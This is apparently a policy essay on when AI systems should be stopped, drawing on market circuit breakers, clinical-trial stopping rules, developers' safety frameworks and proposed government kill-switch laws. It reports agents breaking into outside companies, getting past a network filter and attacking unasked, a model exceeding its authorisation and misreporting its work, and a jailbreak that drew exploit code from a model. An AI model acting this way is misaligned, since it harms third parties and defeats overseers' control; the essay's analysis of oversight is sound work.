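Even with decades of market data, people disagree about whether the halts help. The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its own system. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan article, the finance professor Hui Chen finds no obvious signs that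 the market had stopped working before the halts, and suggests that it would probably have been fine without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Similarly, an operator that suspends an AI system often can't tell whether the system would have gone on to do harm.

Chen and his co-authors also found that prices become more volatile as the market approaches a trigger. In their model, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early, which makes the halt more likely. This is known as the magnet effect, and China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced triggers of 5% and 7%. The German broadcaster DW reported that when trading resumed after a 5% halt on January 7, it took one minute to reach the 7% limit. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), the regulator suspended the mechanism that day and said it had amplified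 volatility.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the American levels. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% level, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% without reaching the 13% level. But a few days can't rule out an effect that only makes a halt more likely. Chen's data cover seven years, though volatility might rise in a falling market whatever the rules.

An AI shutdown threshold could have a mild magnet effect if customers who expected a suspension rushed to finish their work first, putting more load on a system that was already behaving strangely. An operator could reduce this effect by restricting new work before announcing that a suspension is near.

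The rules for restarting a model should differ from those for reopening a market. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because traders have had time to gather information and new buyers may appear. A suspended model has the same weights after 15 minutes as before, so it should stay off until somebody has found the fault or ruled one out.

### When do doctors stop a clinical trial?

A clinical trial can reveal halfway through that a treatment harms patients, so many trials have a data monitoring committee that reviews the results as they come in and recommends whether to continue. In FEAST, a trial of fluid treatment for critically ill children in Africa, only the committee saw outcomes separately for each treatment, according to *When enough is enough*. It could recommend stopping the trial, dropping one treatment or ending recruitment for a particular group of patients, options similar to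 the graded responses described above.

Statisticians usually set the boundaries for stopping a trial before it begins. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes three common boundaries, including Haybittle–Peto. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a trial of therapies for people who have lost language, uses Haybittle–Peto as guidance, under which a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed to justify stopping. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.3% of the time in any one review.

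The boundary has to be strict because the committee conducts more than one review, and a chance result could cross the boundary at any of them. This problem is severe in AI monitoring. If a monitor wrongly flags a safe system in 1% of its checks and runs 100 independent checks, it has a 63% chance of flagging the system at least once. The 1% in the worked example must therefore be the false-alarm rate for the whole period between decisions. An operator that treats it as the rate for a single check will badly overestimate how strongly an alarm indicates that the system is unsafe.

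Flukes can also mislead developers after a shutdown. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* warns that many trials that stop early for benefit seem to do so on a "random high", when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. Similarly, if an operator suspends a model when its measured misbehaviour peaks, the model will tend to do better on the next test even if nobody has changed anything, and the developer could mistake this for a successful repair. A fair test before restarting would run the old and repaired versions side by side on new cases.

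Trials also usually have a lower threshold for stopping early for harm than for benefit, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a law firm's summary of a draft from the US drug regulator. This fits the basic rule, because missing a harm is worse than waiting longer to confirm a benefit.

Even so, the FEAST protocol required "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better than the other, a threshold far above 0.5%. If that phrase means 95% certainty, the basic rule would justify it only if a mistaken stop were 19 times as bad as a missed one. That could be true of a trial that will guide the treatment of millions of children, since a trial that ends too early may never settle its question. But a mistaken suspension would hardly be that much worse than a missed one if an operator could reverse it the next morning.

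Stopping boundaries in clinical trials often leave room for judgement. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, asks researchers to explain their stopping rules and name who makes the final decision. It includes an example in which a trial may continue after crossing a boundary. This discretion can go too far. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that many protocols leave the guidelines vague or omit them.

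Discretion works best when the people exercising it have no stake in the result. An AI developer's managers do have a stake, so a threshold they can override at will gives little protection. It would be better if crossing the threshold suspended the system by default and an outside committee could lift the suspension.

### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, the trading firm that O'Brien and colleagues use as a warning, had limits in 2012 but had not connected them to a mechanism that would stop trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, reports that a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On August 1, the eighth server ran an old, defective program that kept sending orders after Knight had already filled them. The server turned 212 customer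 orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the orders, and Knight ended up with purchases and short sales worth about $6.65 billion. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits or issue automatic alerts. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies.

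The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If Knight's staff had taken the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for checking an alert, the firm would have lost about $300 million during the check alone. When losses can build up this quickly, the stop has to be automatic and people should investigate afterwards. If harm builds up over days, someone can check first, which makes a false shutdown much less likely.

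Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old program too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. If they had disconnected the order system as soon as they saw the position growing, a mistaken repair would not have sent more orders to the market.

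## When have developers stopped their own systems?

Knight's technicians had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Most leading AI developers have published something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised to write safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting the worst risks of their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve companies that have published a framework and six that promised one but have not published it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

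### What developers have promised

Anthropic originally pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, according to TIME's 2024 article *Inside Anthropic*. By May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy also committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short, and mentioned withdrawing a model already in use as a last resort. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical article on an anonymous website, the company will now pause only if its leaders decide that it is leading the AI race and that the danger is "material". Semafor similarly reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

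Anthropic argues that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards. It explained this reasoning publicly and at length, unlike other companies that weakened their frameworks. But if a company pauses only while it has a lead, the pause itself shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and finds a danger that will take six months to fix. After four months its competitors have caught up, and it may resume even though the fix needs another two months.

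OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two main capability thresholds. The framework doesn't cover withdrawing a model that customers use. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. These terms date from before the Hugging Face incident, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

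The wording of xAI's clause is much weaker. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Any company may shut down its own system, so the clause adds nothing. The February 2025 draft had "would" in places where the final version, from that August, has "may". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the ones for hacking.

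Google DeepMind barely mentions stopping. Version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. The previous version named three internal councils with a role in such decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who would decide to stop a model.

### How the clauses scored

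In the assessment, researchers from a group called SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for something the company doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criterion on stopping is whether a company has a clear policy to put development on hold when it can't achieve the safeguards it requires. One researcher gave the first score on this criterion, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

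| Score for the policy on halting development | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

No company scored above 50%, the score for partial implementation with important gaps. Meta's clause, for example, firmly commits it to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta need not stop if a competitor's model could do the same damage.

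The criterion makes up only 3.25% of the overall score, so a company that scored 50% on it could delete its stopping clause and lose less than two points out of 100. xAI's 50% looks generous, because its wording is discretionary and the researchers intended to mark that down. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and version 3.0 would presumably score lower.

The researchers acknowledge that they scored published documents, not conduct. A company would therefore score well for a strict policy that it ignores, and badly for a vague one even if it stops its systems readily. Developers' actions in 2026 are better evidence of how they behave.

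### The stops of 2026

Developers had occasionally held models back before. In the summer of 2022 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, decided not to release the first version of Claude, partly because he wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

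The second delay was much shorter. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than feared and released it slightly late. Amodei, who was closing an investment round at the time, called the delay "painful". The Responsible Scaling Policy already provided for this kind of situation, so this is a fairly clear case of a written policy delaying a release, though only by days.

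Stops became far more common in 2026. The table excludes the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a government order.

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | What prompted it | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its hacking abilities | About four months, until a similar model was ready with safeguards |
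| July 5 | OpenAI | Cyber tests | Loss of administrator-level control of an internal service | Two days, until OpenAI had rebuilt the service |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Runs in which agents were breaking into its own systems | A monitoring alert | Unclear |
| July and August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | The discovery that Claude had broken into three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
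| August 7 | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | The possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking | For as long as the work fell short of the controls |
| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release; its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 |
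| September 20 to 25 | OpenAI | One training run, then most work with its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter | No end date announced |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended, until safeguards improve |
| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a wish to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
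| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Until the filters improve |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and pretraining is the first stage of training, before it.)

Anthropic never made the early version of Mythos generally available. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had access to a preview from April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, only to a small group working on cyber defence and infrastructure.

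OpenAI described its August pauses in a September post called *Path to Astra*. A broader pause followed. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on September 20 and questioned a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

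OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It gave no date and published no test for resuming, so nobody outside the company can tell from the announcement whether the pause has ended.

OpenAI explained its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra more fully. It confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Citizen. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. The model also fell short in reporting its work to users. A model with both faults is especially hard to supervise, because it may exceed its instructions and then give a poor account of what it did. This is probably the most creditable of OpenAI's stops, because it came before any customer had the model and at an awkward time for the company. OpenAI announced no similar withdrawal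 of GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out attacks unasked in AISI's simulations.

Unlike most of the other cases, Anthropic's delayed training run did not result from an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

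Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Did a written trigger produce any of these stops?

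OpenAI's pause of August 7 came closest to a developer stopping its own system under a threshold set in advance. OpenAI had defined its Critical level before Astra existed, and it restricted internal work on the model once it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. But the trigger did little to determine what OpenAI did next. The company restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, declared on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. It limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

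This may well be consistent with OpenAI's framework, if the duty to halt ends once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI judges whether they are. A threshold like this leads to a stop only if the developer finds its own safeguards inadequate, and it has commercial reasons not to.

GPT-6.1 Astra also failed to meet a standard that seems to have existed before the test. Jain called that standard "extremely high", but OpenAI published no number for it, so an outsider couldn't have predicted the result. Anthropic likewise judged for itself that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and that its next training run should wait.

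The remaining stops, including Anthropic's, came after something had already gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed them on July 30. They dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Even a clearly worded trigger, such as "stop the test if an agent reaches a real company's network", would have had no effect for three months because nobody had noticed that its condition was met.

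### Did customers lose anything?

The stops in the table affected training, internal tests and models not yet on general release. None clearly took a product away from people using it. The one doubtful case is OpenAI's September pause, which covered "inference with tool-use". That means running a model that can act through other software, which many customers do, but press reports described the pause as one of training.

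Anthropic's pause on releases also had a limited effect on customers. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models but kept releasing others, including updates to Mythos and Fable. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

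Halting an internal test is far less disruptive than cutting off millions of users, so under the basic rule it requires less evidence. We should therefore expect most stops to happen inside the company, and this pattern isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. But the pattern also means that we can learn little from the events of 2026 about whether a developer would withdraw a profitable model for safety reasons. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 doesn't settle this either, since users kept the service and got the previous version back.

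### Does voluntary stopping work?

Developers have stopped their own systems without a law that required it, while competing hard with one another. In April 2026, when Anthropic was holding back Mythos, Bau (2026) wrote that the company had seen a real danger in its own laboratory and paused although there was "real money to be made". Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay.

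Anthropic held Mythos back after removing its promise to pause, so the company still acted cautiously under a weaker promise, at least while it was ahead. This fits the new policy, under which Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on its lead, but it doesn't show what the company would do if a competitor were ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that one company's caution can spread to others. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. In September, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising independent evaluators access like an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both promises but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it offered, partly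 because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Most voluntary stops came late, which is the first argument against relying on them. In August, thezvi complained in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had detected its agents' message board only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline is arguably worse for the company, because it shows that staff saw an agent using the board in May and let the tests continue. Google's case suggests that outsiders may not know about other failures. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on September 18, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

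Announced stops are also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the new run begin. The company had already mentioned the delay in October in its share-sale prospectus, listing slower progress as a risk to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so there probably was some delay. But outsiders can't tell from the prospectus how long the company would have waited anyway, or whether the safety work needed the time.

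The commercial cost of the delay is hard to judge too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution was worth more, because Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

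A six-week delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and continued at the doubled rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, the company would still make about 1.8 times (2 × 46/52) as much progress as in a full year at the old rate. The actual reduction will probably be smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to secure its weights before it has a more dangerous model to protect.

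Voluntary stopping would be hardest if no amount of extra work could fix the danger. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi doubts that the company would recognise this if it were true. The doubt is reasonable, since Anthropic has not published what evidence would change its mind, and its leaders would have to reach that conclusion against the interests of their employees and shareholders.

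Developers therefore seem fairly reliable at stopping their own systems when the system is internal, the delay is short and the danger is already visible. They are much less reliable when stopping would mean losing customers or falling behind competitors. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single careless company could endanger the public. He wants the authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping first, at least among companies under the same government.

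## When may a government order a shutdown?

In June 2026, the US government forced Amodei's company, Anthropic, to withdraw two of its models, days after he had called for governments to be able to block dangerous ones. It used export controls, which Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes officials had never before used to limit access to an AI model. The government had the power to stop the models but no rules for deciding when it should. Lawmakers have since proposed several such rules.

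### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to suspend access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department cited national security but gave no details of the danger.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

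David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration had used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also objected to the standard the order implied, arguing that recalling a model for a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases in the industry, because every developer's safeguards have one.

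Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised the government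 earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for its research. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its promises.

The suspension seems to have achieved little. Anthropic tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have quickly switched to another model, so the loss prevented by the suspension (*L* in the basic rule) was close to zero. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have known things they couldn't publish. A pause of a day or two to check Amazon's report might have been reasonable, since nobody could yet be sure how far the technique would reach, but a worldwide suspension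 of 18 days is much harder to defend on the public evidence.

### An export rule without a standard

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence, without public rule-making. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for this letter uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses it feared.

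Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that they didn't already cover it.

The government can argue that foreign access to a model leaks some of what its weights contain. Someone abroad can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. But the export rules generally don't treat the mere possibility of laborious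 copying as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible. His main criticism is that the order was "a standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. No rule specified how dangerous a model had to be before the department could stop it, or how good the evidence had to be. Anthropic therefore couldn't have known beforehand what would satisfy the government, and a judge would have had little basis for reviewing the decision. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

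### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the bill, a company would carry out any order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

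The Act applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the $500 million to come from "such technology". If that means the particular model, no model would be covered in the year of its release. A court might instead count a company's revenue from all its large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who must update the definitions every year, could also close the gap, but then the official who issues shutdown orders would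 decide who is subject to them. Under either reading of "such technology", the Act would not cover a developer that has trained a very dangerous model but sells nothing.

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, meaning one of four triggers: deaths or economic damage, concealment from monitoring, interference with a shutdown instruction (apparently even by a human employee), or loss of control. Loss of control is the broadest trigger. It applies when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. Read literally, this trigger could have covered GPT-4o in April 2025, if winning users' approval counts as a goal.

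A government therefore could not order a shutdown until one of the listed incidents had happened, even if it had strong evidence that a system was about to cause a disaster. But the incident need not be severe, and a system that altered a single minor rule without permission could qualify. Any order must be "proportionate" to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown in that case, but a company might have to go to court to establish this.

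Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The Secretary can then order the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The Secretary can also order milder measures, such as slowing the system or disabling one ability. The emergency clause requires an order to be proportionate only to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and doesn't mention the harm the order might do. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the emergency clause doesn't repeat that duty.

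A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which keeps an emergency stop reversible. It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. But the Act doesn't set a date on which an order expires or specify what a company must show before it can restart. A suspension could easily last for months because nobody has to renew it.

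The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The court has no deadline to rule, so the only fast review under the Act is by the Secretary, who issued the order.

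Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the larger fine is about 15 times its daily income. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by closing its whole service. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably be harder to ignore than the fine.

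As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session. If it became law in December, the department would have until about March 2027 to write the first rules.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could act before an incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't allow, although an imminent risk is harder to prove than a death toll. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that one of the FRONTIER Act's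 sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

### Would the Act have applied in 2026?

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the sponsors intended the bill to address both the Hugging Face attack and the concerns about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to either.

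The Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test of hacking ability. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they were running code on another company's servers. The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI had lost control of the test. But the Act does not set that requirement for "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase. The main model was also an internal prototype, and the Act covers only technology that a company makes available to others. To be covered, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would have needed $500 million in revenue the year before.

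Some exclusion for testing is necessary because researchers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown, but it should apply only within the test environment. A better rule would cover any conduct that reaches a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part, whether or not the model is on sale.

Even with that change, an order would have come too late, because OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

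The Fable 5 case fails for other reasons. Nobody had shown that the jailbreak caused any damage, and the people who bypassed the safeguards were researchers testing the model. The Act deals mainly with systems that depart from their developers' intentions, while Commerce feared that people would misuse a model that did what they asked. Even if Congress passed the Act, the department could still use export controls again, the power that Rozenshtein criticised.

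### California's proposal

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. Critics feared it would stifle innovation and damage open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

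Newsom changed course after the break-ins of 2026. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a way to require a kill switch, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Four outside experts advised on the resulting plan, which he unveiled on November 18. It goes further than SB 1047's shutdown duty because the state itself could order an immediate shutdown.

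UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan under which state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would then investigate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system.

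On paper this is better than the federal bill because it sets a standard of evidence, allows action before a disaster and requires officials to lift the order when the danger has "passed". That last requirement needs more work, because a model doesn't become safer just by being switched off. Somebody must define what repair or test would be enough to lift the order.

The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff confirmed unauthorised activity on June 27. If that activity had counted as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by June 29, twelve days before the attack began, while a 15-day deadline would have allowed one as late as July 12, in the middle of the attack.

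None of this is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". A federal law could still limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. On November 19 its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but the revised text had not appeared a week later. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

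### Europe and the UK

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. That would suit a model whose risks emerge gradually, but it is a slow way to deal with an agent that is breaking into other companies' servers.

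The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. A company could withdraw a model from customers in every member state and still run it in Virginia, for its own staff or for customers elsewhere. Withdrawal might be enough for a danger such as bad medical advice, but a model that can attack computers anywhere would remain about as dangerous to Europeans as before.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The full headline adds that these superintelligences are "created in the US", which is the main practical difficulty for a British switch. The UK could order companies to stop serving British users or to switch off machines on British soil, but it would need American help to stop a model in an American data centre. A British power used alone would therefore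 probably achieve little, but it could still be useful, because a country that hosts data centres may need to switch them off quickly when another government asks for help.

The table compares the powers as they stood in late November 2026.

| Power | Who decides | What must be true first | What officials can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | No standard specific to AI models | Require a licence for foreign access | In force; controls on the two models lifted June 30 |
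| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Order proportionate measures, up to a shutdown | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development | Introduced in the House |
| California's proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Order the least restrictive effective measure, up to a shutdown | Recommendation only |
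| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |

### Should governments have this power?

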